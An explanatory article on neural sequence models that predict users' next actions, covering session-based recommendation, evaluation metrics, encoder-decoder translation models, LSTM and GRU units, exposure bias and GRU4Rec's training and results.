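# Sequence-to-sequence models for predicting what users do next

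## What it means to predict a user's next action

Sequence models of user behaviour are neural networks that predict what a person will do next from a time-ordered record of what that person has done. Shops, music services and video platforms use these predictions mostly to choose what to recommend. The field developed within research on recommender systems, software that helps people find items they may want in a large collection.

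A visitor to an online shop opens the page of a running shoe, then a second running shoe, then a pair of socks. The visitor goes back to the second shoe and then looks at a water bottle. The task is to predict the visitor's sixth action.

The five clicks form an action sequence, the time-ordered record of one person's actions. They also form a session, a short action sequence from one visit, often by an unknown user. *A Survey on Session-based Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) builds its definition of a session from single interactions, each a triple of user, item and type of action. If the visitor has not logged in, the user is left out of the triple. If the log also holds only clicks, the action type is left out too, leaving a list of items: shoe A, shoe B, socks, shoe B, bottle.

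Five clicks is a realistic session length. *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2015) describes GRU4Rec, a model trained on a shop log with 7,966,257 sessions and 31,637,239 clicks, about four clicks per session, after single-click sessions were removed. *Session-based Item Recommendation in E-Commerce* (Jannach, Ludewig and Lerche, 2017) uses a larger log from the fashion retailer Zalando, with 7.28 item views and 0.14 purchases per session, or about one purchase every seven sessions. A model that predicts clicks therefore has far more data to learn from than one that predicts purchases.

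In *Sequence-Aware Recommender Systems*, Quadrana, Cremonesi and Jannach (2018) call prediction session-based when the model uses only the current session, and session-aware when it also uses the same user's earlier behaviour.

The catalogue is the set of items that a model may predict. It had 37,483 items in the shop log that Hidasi and colleagues used and about 460,000 at Zalando. The model usually ranks the whole catalogue from the most to the least likely next item.

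To compute with items, a network represents each one as an item embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, keep these lists in a matrix $M$ with one row per item. When their model, SASRec, reads "shoe B", it fetches that item's row. The network then condenses the rows for the first $t$ clicks into one vector $F_t$, and the score of any item $i$ as the next click is the dot product of that vector with the item's own row:

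$$r_{i,t} = F_t \cdot M_i$$

The model represents a user by their clicks so far, so it doesn't need a separate vector for each user. Kang and McAuley tried adding such vectors and found no improvement.

### What counts as "next"

Suppose the visitor next clicks on shoelaces, then clicks on shoe B, then buys shoe B. In next-item prediction, the only correct prediction is the shoelaces. A model that predicts the next several actions has to predict all three, usually in order. A model with a time window has to predict actions the visitor will take within, say, a day, in any order. Quadrana and colleagues describe an advertising system of this last kind, which used one day of a user's behaviour to predict the set of ads the user would click the next day.

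Most of the literature is on next-item prediction. Wang and colleagues found no published work on recommending the whole remainder of a session. Predicting the next item is convenient because every click in a log can serve as the correct answer for the clicks before it, and a shop that refreshes its recommendations after each click only needs to predict one step ahead. But it can be too strict. Yuan, He and colleagues (2019), in *Future Data Helps Training*, point out that someone who has bought a phone may look at a case, earphones and a screen protector in any order. If the customer happens to look at the case first, a next-item test counts ranking the earphones first as an error, even though it was a reasonable prediction. *Integrating Item Relevance in Training Loss for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2023) addresses this problem by training and testing on several future items at once.

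### Two senses of "sequence-to-sequence"

The strict sense comes from machine translation. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state forward. One LSTM, the encoder, compressed an English sentence into a vector $v$ of fixed size. The other, the decoder, wrote the French sentence from that vector, one word at a time:

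$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The input has $T$ elements and the output has $T'$, which may differ from $T$. Each output depends on the outputs before it, and the decoder stops when it produces a special end marker. For the shopping visit, such a model would read five clicks and predict, for instance, three further actions.

Sutskever and colleagues also note that a plain recurrent network can already map one sequence to another when the alignment between them is known beforehand. Next-click prediction is such a case, and the loose sense of the term rests on it. The model receives clicks 1 to 4 and has to output clicks 2 to 5, that is, the same sequence shifted by one place:

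| Position | The model has seen | It must predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shoe A | shoe B |
| 2 | shoe A, shoe B | socks |
| 3 | shoe A, shoe B, socks | shoe B |
| 4 | shoe A, shoe B, socks, shoe B | bottle |

Yuan and colleagues call this training sequence-to-sequence, although the output always has the same length as the input and no second network generates it. One pass over a session of five clicks yields four training examples. The older alternative cuts the session into four prefixes and trains on each separately, which teaches the model the same conditional probabilities but can take much longer. After training, a shop using a model that is sequence-to-sequence in this loose sense looks only at the prediction for the last position.

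GRU4Rec, SASRec and the convolutional network NextItNet fit the loose sense. The strict sense covers translation systems and models that generate several future actions. Recent generative recommenders also fit the strict sense, but more narrowly, because the sequence their decoders generate piece by piece is a short code for a single item. BERT4Rec fits neither sense well because it hides some items in the middle of a sequence and learns to fill them in from the items on both sides.

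A paper may use the words "encoder" and "decoder" for a model that predicts only one next action. *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation* (2017) presents its model, NARM, as an encoder-decoder, but Yuan and colleagues class it as sequence-to-one because its decoder produces a single ranking of the items. *MISApp* (2026) uses an encoder and a decoder, both built as Transformers (networks in which every position uses information directly from other positions), and also predicts only the next app on a phone.

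### What came before neural sequence models

The simplest predictor ranks items by popularity and gives every visitor the same list, ignoring the five clicks. Hidasi and colleagues also tested a variant that ranks items by how often they occur in the current session, which would put shoe B first in the example. This variant does well where people return to the same items.

Item-to-item co-occurrence finds items that tend to appear in the same sessions as the one on the screen. Hidasi and colleagues computed the similarity of two items as the number of sessions that contain both, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of sessions that contain each. If 100 sessions include shoe B, 400 include the socks and 40 include both, the similarity is 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.2. Amazon built its recommendations on the same principle, with an algorithm that, as the IEEE Computer Society describes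 it, pairs the items a user has bought or rated with similar ones. Session-based systems commonly apply the method only to the latest click. The method also ignores order, so it gives a memory card after a camera the same score as a camera after a memory card, although only the first is a sensible suggestion.

Matrix factorisation starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, in which most cells are empty. It learns a short vector for every user and every item, and estimates each missing cell as the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector. *Deep Learning based Recommender System* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a linear combination of user and item factors. The method captures lasting taste but ignores the order of actions, so the same five clicks in reverse would give the same prediction. It also has no vector for an anonymous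 visitor.

A first-order Markov chain does use order. It estimates the probability of the next item from the current one by counting:

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{number of times } j \text{ directly followed } i}{\text{number of times anything directly followed } i}$$

In the example, it would look up what people click after the water bottle and ignore the shoes and socks, which are much better evidence of what this visitor came for. *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013, originally from 2002) builds a Markov chain of user behaviour from short runs of past choices, intended as the starting point for a system that would also weigh the long-term effects of each recommendation.

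The number of probabilities a Markov chain must estimate grows rapidly with the length of its memory. With 37,483 items there are about 1.4 billion possible pairs of current and next item. Hidasi and colleagues' log contains fewer than 24 million transitions, so even if no transition ever repeated, more than 98% of the pairs would have no observation. Conditioning on the last two clicks raises the number of combinations to about 53 trillion. Researchers reduced the problem in various ways, for example by factorising the transition table so that other users' behaviour helps fill the gaps in one user's data. Neural sequence models avoid the table by compressing a history of any length into a vector, and they can apply what they learn from one history to similar ones.

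### From scores to probabilities

A network's raw scores can be any numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $I$ is the catalogue. If a shop had only three items, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Cross-entropy measures how badly such a forecast fits what happened. For one prediction it is $-\log \hat p_{i^+}$, where $i^+$ is the item the person chose. In the three-item shop, the loss is 0.41 if the visitor clicks the highest-scoring item and 2.41 if the visitor clicks the lowest-scoring one. A model that spread its probability evenly over 37,483 items would have a loss of about 10.5. Training adjusts the embeddings and the network's other weights to lower the loss over the whole log. *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss* (2023)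 sums the loss over every position of the sequence, which makes its training sequence-to-sequence in the loose sense.

The formula raises two difficulties. First, as Petrov and Macdonald (2023) stress in *gSASRec*, the log never contains the true probabilities. It records one chosen item per step, which counts as 1, and every other item in the catalogue counts as 0, even those the visitor would have been nearly as likely to choose. Second, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole catalogue at every position. Petrov and Macdonald calculate that the scores alone need 51 gigabytes of memory for a batch of 64 sequences of 200 items and a catalogue of a million. Many models therefore use negative sampling, which compares the true item with only a few others.

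### How researchers score a prediction

In the standard test, researchers hide an action the user took, have the model rank possible next actions, and check where the hidden action ranks. Three measures are common, and they average each over all test cases.

- Recall@k is 1 if the true item is among the top $k$ and 0 otherwise.
- MRR@k (mean reciprocal rank) is 1 divided by the item's rank, or 0 if the rank is below the top $k$.
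- NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ when there is a single true item, or 0 if the rank is below the top $k$.

Suppose that in three test cases the true items rank 1st, 4th and 30th.

| Rank of the true item | Recall@20 | MRR@20 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

If a better model moved the second item from 4th place to 2nd, Recall@20 would stay at 0.67, while MRR@20 would rise to 0.50 and NDCG@10 to 0.54. Hidasi and colleagues consider recall the right measure when a page shows all its recommendations equally prominently, and MRR when users must scroll to see the lower ones. Scores are comparable only when models are tested the same way. Some papers rank the true item against a small random sample instead of the whole catalogue, and some let later data leak into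 training. Either practice can change which model seems best.

### Actions without reasons

All of these measures score a prediction by how well it matches the log, which records actions but usually not the reasons for them. Quadrana and colleagues observe that most work implicitly assumes that the action a person took next was also the best thing to recommend. The visitor in the example may have returned to shoe B because it was the favourite, because shoe A was out of stock, or by mistake, and the log would show the same click in each case. A missing click is even harder to interpret. Hidasi and colleagues note that the person may have disliked the item but more probably didn't know it existed.

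The Zalando log was unusually rich because it recorded discounts and the recommendations each visitor saw. After clicking on a recommended item, visitors bought it 8.12% of the time if it was on sale and 0.45% of the time if it was not. Without the price field, a model could have explained that difference only as one of taste. Of the recommendations that ended in a purchase, 44% were for items the customer had already seen. Jannach and colleagues say they cannot know whether the reminder caused the sale.

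Some recent work tries to infer the reasons for users' actions. *SessionIntentBench* (2025) treats a shopper's intention as a hidden state that the model must estimate from the products already viewed before predicting the next one. *Act2Intention* (2026) applies a similar idea to phone use. One model describes each action in words from screenshots taken before and after it, and others divide the sequence into stretches and infer an intention for each. An inferred intention may well improve the forecast, but a correct forecast is weak evidence for the intention because different reasons can lead to the same click.

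The service itself is one of the unrecorded reasons for what users do. Hidasi and colleagues collected their second dataset from a video platform where several algorithms were already placing recommendations beside each video, and they acknowledge that these influenced what people watched. A feedback loop begins this way, because a model trained on that log learns partly from viewers' tastes and partly from the earlier algorithms' choices.

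## Encoder-decoder networks move from translation to user logs, 2014 to 2016

Researchers developed encoder-decoder networks to translate sentences, and by 2016 others had trained them on search queries and on clicks on job adverts. Their parts and the difficulties of training them stayed much the same when the data changed from sentences to user actions.

### The translation model of 2014

Sutskever and colleagues trained their LSTM encoder and decoder on 12 million English-French sentence pairs. The vector $v$ passed to the decoder was the encoder's state after the last input word. The encoder had four layers of 1,000 cells and kept two numbers per cell, so $v$ held 8,000 numbers regardless of sentence length.

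The decoder starts from $v$ and uses a softmax to give each of 80,000 French words a probability. The system picks a word, and the decoder reads it as its next input. Training adjusts both networks together. The error on each French word passes back through the decoder into the encoder, so the encoder learns to keep the information the decoder needs.

The network translated much better when the researchers fed in the English words in reverse order and left the French as it was. Its BLEU score, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one, rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, but they believe the reversal helped by bringing the first words of the two sentences close together.

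In *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, Neubig (2017) calculates the distances between matching words in a simplified case where the first English word matches the first French word, the second the second, and so on. In a ten-word sentence read forwards, every English word is ten steps from its French counterpart. If the input is read backwards, the first pair is one step apart, the second three steps, and the last nineteen. The average is still ten, but training can pick up the short links first and then the longer ones. Reversing the input relies on the two languages having similar word order. Action sequences already contain a short link, because the encoder reads the latest action last, just before prediction begins.

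An ensemble of five reversed networks, which combines their predictions, scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase.

A fixed-size vector limits how much information about a long input reaches the decoder. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reported that translation quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer, perhaps because the network lost some topics to retain others. Sutskever and colleagues saw no decline below 35 words and only a slight one on the longest sentences, which they credit to reversing the word order of the input. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) instead proposed attention, which lets the decoder look back at the whole input.

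Earlier in 2014, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues had described a similar pair of networks in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their decoder receives the encoder's summary at every step, whereas the decoder of Sutskever and colleagues receives it only at the start. Cho's team used the network only to score the phrase pairs of a conventional translation system, which raised that system's BLEU from 33.30 to 33.87. The paper's more lasting contribution was a new recurrent unit, now known as the GRU.

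### Inside the LSTM and the GRU

A plain recurrent network computes its new state from the current input $x_t$ and its old state $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $W$, $U$ and $b$ are weights adjusted in training, and $\tanh$ squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network replaces its whole state at every step, which makes early actions hard to remember and hard to learn from. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, about 1% of the signal is left after 20 steps. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. Cho and colleagues could not get meaningful results from plain units.

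The LSTM adds a memory cell $c_t$, which it updates mainly by addition:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ produces numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a gate near 0 blocks a value and a gate near 1 lets it through. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $\tilde c_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes to the rest of the network. Each step back along the memory cell multiplies the error signal by roughly $f_t$. If the forget gate is 0.98 at every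 step, about two thirds of the signal is left after 20 steps.

The original LSTM of the 1990s had no forget gate, as Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM*. They compared the standard unit with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better, and the parts that mattered most were the forget gate and the $\tanh$ in the last equation.

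The GRU does without the separate memory cell:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h) \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. When $r_t$ is near 0, the unit computes the candidate as if the current action were the first in the sequence. The update gate $z_t$ then sets how far the state moves from its old value towards the candidate.

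Suppose one entry of the old state is 0.5, its candidate is −0.4 and the update gate is 0.2. The new value is

$$(1 - 0.2) \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.4) = 0.40 - 0.08 = 0.32$$

The entry keeps most of its old value. The equations above follow *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014). Cho and colleagues instead defined the update gate as the share of the old state to keep, and with their formula the same numbers give −0.22. An LSTM can set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add independently. With a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0.2, it would keep all of the old 0.5 and add −0.08, for a memory of 0.42.

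*Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) reduces the differences between the two units to four:

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the new content | Its own input gate | Whatever share the old state gives up |
| Old state inside the candidate | Enters in full | Passes through the reset gate |
| Squashing before output | $\tanh$ of the memory cell | None |
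| Scaling of the output | Output gate | None |

The GRU needs three sets of weights where the LSTM needs four, so a GRU network can have more units for the same number of weights. When Chung and colleagues compared networks of equal size, the GRU was best on three of four music datasets, though by small margins. The LSTM did better on one of two raw speech datasets and the GRU on the other, and both were far ahead of the plain unit. They concluded that the choice between the GRU and the LSTM may depend on the data.

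### Teacher forcing and generation

Suppose a decoder has to predict the three actions that follow the shopping visit described earlier: a click on shoelaces, a click on shoe B and the purchase of shoe B. Early in training it may well predict socks first. Under teacher forcing, the training procedure counts the error, then feeds in the true action, shoelaces, before the decoder makes its second prediction. The decoder is therefore trained at every step on a realistic history, even while its own predictions are poor.

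In use, the decoder has no true future actions to read, so it predicts one action, takes that prediction as its next input and continues. This is called autoregressive decoding. The simplest version, greedy decoding, takes the most likely action at each step, but this may miss the most likely sequence. Suppose the decoder gives shoe B a probability of 0.5 as the first action and shoelaces 0.4, so greedy decoding takes shoe B. If no action after shoe B has a probability above 0.3, the best two-action sequence starting with shoe B has a probability of at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If shoe B follows shoelaces with a probability of 0.6, the sequence of shoelaces and then shoe B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

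Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sequences. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next item and keeps only the $k$ most probable results. With $k = 2$ it would find the better sequence in the example. The running time grows in proportion to $k$, but a narrow beam may be enough. The ensemble of Sutskever and colleagues scored 33.0 with one candidate, 34.5 with two and 34.8 with twelve. Neubig explains that beam search also favours short outputs, because each extra step multiplies the sequence's probability by another number below 1. A common correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the sequence's length.

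Beam search finds sequences to which the model assigns high probability, but it cannot make those probabilities more accurate. A model that predicts each action correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, predicts five in a row correctly about 8% of the time ($0.6^5 \approx 0.078$).

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) explains that real errors are not independent, because one bad output leaves the decoder with an unfamiliar history, which makes another bad output more likely. If accuracy is 60% when every earlier prediction was right and 30% after the first mistake, the chance of five correct predictions is still 8%, but accuracy at the fifth step drops to 34%.

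In training the decoder sees only true histories, but in use it sees its own predictions. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) tested an LSTM that labelled short slices of recorded speech. It got 15.0% of the labels wrong when given the true previous label and 46.0% when given its own, although the first figure comes from the validation set and the second from the test set. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the network relied too heavily on the previous label, since neighbouring slices often share one, and made too little use of the sound. A model trained on a log in which people often repeat their last action might learn the same shortcut.

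Their remedy, scheduled sampling, has the decoder read the true previous output with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of training, and its own prediction otherwise. Training starts with $\epsilon$ high, often at 1, and gradually lowers it, so the network reads more of its own predictions as they improve. In the speech task, this cut the error rate from 46.0% to 34.5%. A network that read only its own predictions from the start did nearly as well there, at 35.8%, but in image captioning the gradual schedule was essential. On BLEU-4, a version of the BLEU score, ordinary training scored 28.8, scheduled sampling 30.6, and training only on the network's own predictions 11.2.

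Ranzato and colleagues objected that scheduled sampling changes the input but not the target. If the decoder predicts shoe B first in the shopping example, the training procedure may feed in shoe B and then use it as the next target too, because it is second in the log. They proposed using reinforcement learning to train on a score for the whole output sequence, after a first phase of ordinary training. With greedy decoding, their method was more accurate than an ordinarily trained network with beam search, and at least ten times faster than that network with a beam of ten.

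How much exposure bias matters seems to depend on the data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that it does little harm to language models on text, but finds a considerable loss of quality when a model generates sound. Next-click models such as GRU4Rec avoid the problem in normal use because they receive the visitor's real click before making the next prediction. The problem returns when a model must predict several actions or a whole list of items at once. *PSG* (2026) describes a model that reorders recommendation lists and generates items in pairs, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up.

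### Search queries

Search logs were a natural place to try the translation model on user behaviour because a person's searches are both text and a sequence of actions. In *A Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder-Decoder for Generative Context-Aware Query Suggestion*, Sordoni, Bengio and colleagues (2015) used a log from the web company AOL with about 17 million queries from 657,426 users in spring 2006. They treated a session as over after 30 minutes of inactivity.

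The model has three GRUs. One reads the words of a query and condenses them into a vector. The second reads these vectors in order and keeps a running summary of the session. The third starts from that summary and generates the next query one word at a time. After "cleveland gallery" and "lake erie art", the model suggested "cleveland indian art", which draws on both queries.

In the main test, the model helped rank 20 candidate queries, including the one the user typed next. Ranking by how often each candidate had followed the latest query gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5334. A ranker with 17 hand-made features reached 0.5563, and adding the model's probability as another feature raised this to 0.5749. The 3.3% gain is modest, and the test covered only sessions in which the true query was already among the candidates.

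The gain grew to 7% in sessions of five or more queries, and to 9.9% when Sordoni and colleagues inserted a very common query, such as "google", at a random point in each session. The network's session-level update gate was largely closed for "google", so the summary of the earlier queries barely changed.

### Job adverts in the RecSys Challenge 2016

The RecSys Challenge, an annual competition for recommender systems, used data from the professional networking site XING in 2016, and 366 teams registered (Abel, Benczúr and colleagues, 2016, *RecSys challenge 2016*). The teams had to predict which adverts each of 150,000 users would click, bookmark or reply to in the following week. The log held 8.8 million such interactions.

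Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Learning and Sequence Modeling for a Job Recommender System*, included an LSTM encoder-decoder in a larger system. They followed the design of Sutskever and colleagues, but their encoder reads the user's profile in a single step instead of reading a sequence. The profile includes details such as job roles, field of study, region and years of experience. The decoder starts from the resulting state and a start marker, and learns to output the user's history one advert at a time, with the true previous advert as input. This is close to next-item prediction with a profile as the starting point.

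Each advert enters the decoder as a set of embeddings for its identity, title, tags, career level, location and other features. Liu and colleagues left out user identities because the network overfitted to them, memorising individual users instead of learning general patterns. They also kept only the 50,000 most frequent adverts and replaced all others with one "unknown" symbol, although 327,000 adverts were active.

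The challenge gave each user's list of recommendations a score

$$S = 20\,(P@2 + P@4 + R + \text{success}) + 10\,(P@6 + P@20)$$

where $P@N$ is the share of the top $N$ adverts that the user acted on, $R$ is the share of the user's chosen adverts that the list included, and success is 1 if the list contained at least one of them. Adding up the scores of all users gives totals in the hundreds of thousands. Liu and colleagues compared their LSTM with two kinds of matrix factorisation, one of which gave more weight to recent interactions:

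| Score in thousands | Without features | With features |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 313 | 312 |
| Matrix factorisation, weighted by time | 347 | 366 |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 313 | 391 |

With the features of users and adverts, the LSTM led the best matrix factorisation by 391 to 366, but without them it trailed by 313 to 347. Liu and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that a sequence model has trouble learning how one advert leads to another when it is given only the adverts' identities. When they counted only adverts that a user had not acted on before, the LSTM was slightly ahead even without features, at 89 to 87, and further ahead with them, at 140 to 130.

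The 25,000-point lead comes from a comparison in which every model trained only on active adverts. Matrix factorisation reached 381 when it also trained on inactive adverts, which the team's LSTM program could not do efficiently. The 391 also appears to come from combining six LSTMs with different random starting weights, which usually scores higher than a single model.

A much simpler method did better than either. Users often returned to adverts they had seen, so Liu and colleagues ranked each user's past adverts with learned weights that favoured recent ones. This scored 299 using only the adverts a user had acted on, and 524 when it also used impressions, the adverts XING had shown the user. Combining all the methods raised the score to 613 and put the team in fifth place. *Job recommendation with Hawkes process* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2016) describes the winning ensemble, which included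 a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. *RecSys Challenge 2016* (2016) describes the runner-up, Mim-Solution, which selected candidate adverts for each user and then ranked them with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the sequence itself helped the LSTM. They made training histories by randomly dropping adverts from the real ones, and sampled enough of these shortened histories to keep each advert about as frequent as before. A model that learned only which adverts were common should have done equally well when trained on them. But the score fell as the number of sampled histories grew, and the complete histories gave the best result.

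Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that sequences carry information beyond frequency, but their test doesn't isolate order, because the adverts that remained in a shortened history kept their original order. The sampling broke the links between neighbouring adverts and removed part of each user's record. Training on many shortened copies of the same histories may also have led to overfitting. Shuffling each history while keeping every advert would have tested order more directly.

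## Recurrent networks learn to rank the next click, 2015 to 2018

GRU4Rec, which Hidasi and colleagues described in 2015, has a single GRU instead of the paired encoder and decoder used in the translation models and the XING job recommender. After each click in a session, it scores items as candidates for the next one. Over the next three years, researchers mostly kept the network and changed how they trained it.

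### One click in, a score for every item out

A click enters the network as a list of 37,483 numbers, one for each item in the shop log, with a 1 for the clicked item and 0 for all the others. Multiplying a weight matrix by this list selects the clicked item's weights, so in practice the program looks them up. The GRU uses these weights and its gates to update its hidden state, which holds 100 or 1,000 numbers. Each item's score is the dot product of the new state with that item's output weights.

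The state is the network's only record of the earlier clicks. Hidasi and colleagues tried feeding in all the previous clicks together with the latest one, but this did not improve accuracy. Extra GRU layers made the predictions worse, perhaps because sessions are short. When a session ends, the program resets the state to zero, so the next session starts with no history even if the same person returns.

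### Training on many sessions side by side

Language models often train on fixed-length pieces of text. This works poorly for sessions, because some have two clicks and others have hundreds, and cutting up a long session would hide how it develops. GRU4Rec instead uses session-parallel mini-batches, in which the network processes a group of examples together, each from a different session, before it adjusts its weights.

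Suppose the batch has three places. The first holds the shopping visit from earlier (shoe A, shoe B, socks, shoe B, bottle), the second holds a session with a tent and a lamp, and the third holds a session with a kettle, a toaster and a mug. Two more sessions are waiting, one with a ball, a pump and a net, and the other with a desk and a chair. Each cell below shows the input and the item the network must predict from it.

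| Step | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shoe A → shoe B | tent → lamp | kettle → toaster |
| 2 | shoe B → socks | ball → pump (new session) | toaster → mug |
| 3 | socks → shoe B | pump → net | desk → chair (new session) |

The second session ends after one step, so the next waiting session takes its place and the program resets that place's state to zero. The other two places keep their states.

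The network adjusts its weights after every step, and the error signal goes back only one step. The state still carries earlier clicks forward, but training doesn't correct how the network handled a click several steps before. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, justify this on the grounds that most sessions are short. Hidasi adds in his 2018 conference slides, *GRU4Rec v2*, that training on longer stretches did not improve accuracy. Such details are easily lost when others rewrite the program, and none of the six third-party versions that Hidasi and Czapp examined had all the features of the original.

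### Other sessions' items as negatives

The shop log contains about 24 million clicks to predict. Scoring all 37,483 items for each one would take almost 900 billion scores in a single pass through the data. GRU4Rec therefore uses negative sampling, and it takes its negatives from the batch itself. For each session, the items that the other sessions must predict serve as the wrong answers. At step 1 the network might produce these scores:

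| Session so far | shoe B | lamp | toaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoe A | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| tent | −1 | **2** | 0 |
| kettle | 0 | 2 | **1** |

The true items are in bold. In the third row the lamp scores higher than the toaster, so training should raise the toaster's score and lower the lamp's. With 50 sessions in a batch, each true item is compared with 49 negatives, and one pass through the log requires computing about 1.2 billion scores.

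Popular items are used as negatives more often, since they are more often the next click in another session. Hidasi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a visitor who ignores a popular item is more likely to have seen it and not wanted it.

### The BPR and TOP1 losses

GRU4Rec needs a loss that falls when the true item's score rises above those of the negatives. One of its two main losses, BPR (Bayesian Personalized Ranking), dates from 2009 and was designed for any model that scores items, including matrix factorisation. In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) object to the usual method of labelling every chosen item 1 and every other item 0. The items a system should recommend in future are among the zeros, so a model flexible enough to fit the labels exactly would score them all 0 and could not rank them.

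Rendle and colleagues trained on pairs instead. If a user has viewed item $i$ but not item $j$, they assume that the user prefers $i$, and they set the probability of that preference to $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r$ is an item's score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. If the pairs are independent, the probability of all the preferences together is a product. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term, $-\log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, for each pair. GRU4Rec averages these terms over its $N$ negatives:

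$$L_{\text{BPR}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Hidasi and colleagues designed the other loss, TOP1, themselves:

$$L_{\text{TOP1}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[\sigma(r_j - r_i) + \sigma(r_j^2)\right]$$

The first term is a smooth approximation of the share of negatives that outrank the true item. The second pulls the negatives' scores towards zero. Without it, scores tended to keep rising, because the same item can be the right answer in one example and a negative in the next.

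For the first row of the table above, the true item scores 1 and the negatives 0 and −1. The BPR loss is $(0.313 + 0.127)/2 = 0.22$. The TOP1 loss is 0.81, of which 0.19 comes from the comparison with the true item and 0.62 from the term that pushes negative scores toward zero. That second term reaches its minimum of 0.5 when every negative scores zero, so the TOP1 loss cannot fall below 0.5.

### Results on the shop's clicks

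The clicks came from the RecSys Challenge 2015, which asked teams to predict purchases using six months of data from a large European online shop (ACM RecSys, *RecSys Challenge 2015*, 2015). Hidasi and colleagues used only the clicks. They tested on the 15,324 sessions from the day after the training period and ranked the whole catalogue for each prediction.

| Method | Recall@20 | MRR@20 |
|---|---|---|
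| Most popular items overall | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Matrix factorisation trained with BPR | 0.257 | 0.062 |
| Most popular items in the session | 0.267 | 0.178 |
| Item-to-item co-occurrence | 0.507 | 0.205 |
| GRU, 100 units, TOP1 | 0.585 | 0.231 |
| GRU, 100 units, BPR | 0.607 | 0.241 |
| GRU, 100 units, cross-entropy | 0.607 | 0.243 |
| GRU, 1,000 units, TOP1 | 0.621 | 0.269 |
| GRU, 1,000 units, BPR | 0.632 | 0.247 |
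| GRU, 1,000 units, cross-entropy | 0.578 | 0.215 |

The network's best recall was 25% higher than that of the co-occurrence method. On a video platform's log, the 1,000-unit network trained with the TOP1 loss raised recall from 0.551 to 0.662. When trained with BPR, the same network had a lower MRR than co-occurrence, 0.314 against 0.338. Because the co-occurrence method uses only the latest click, the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the recurrent network and how much from using the whole session.

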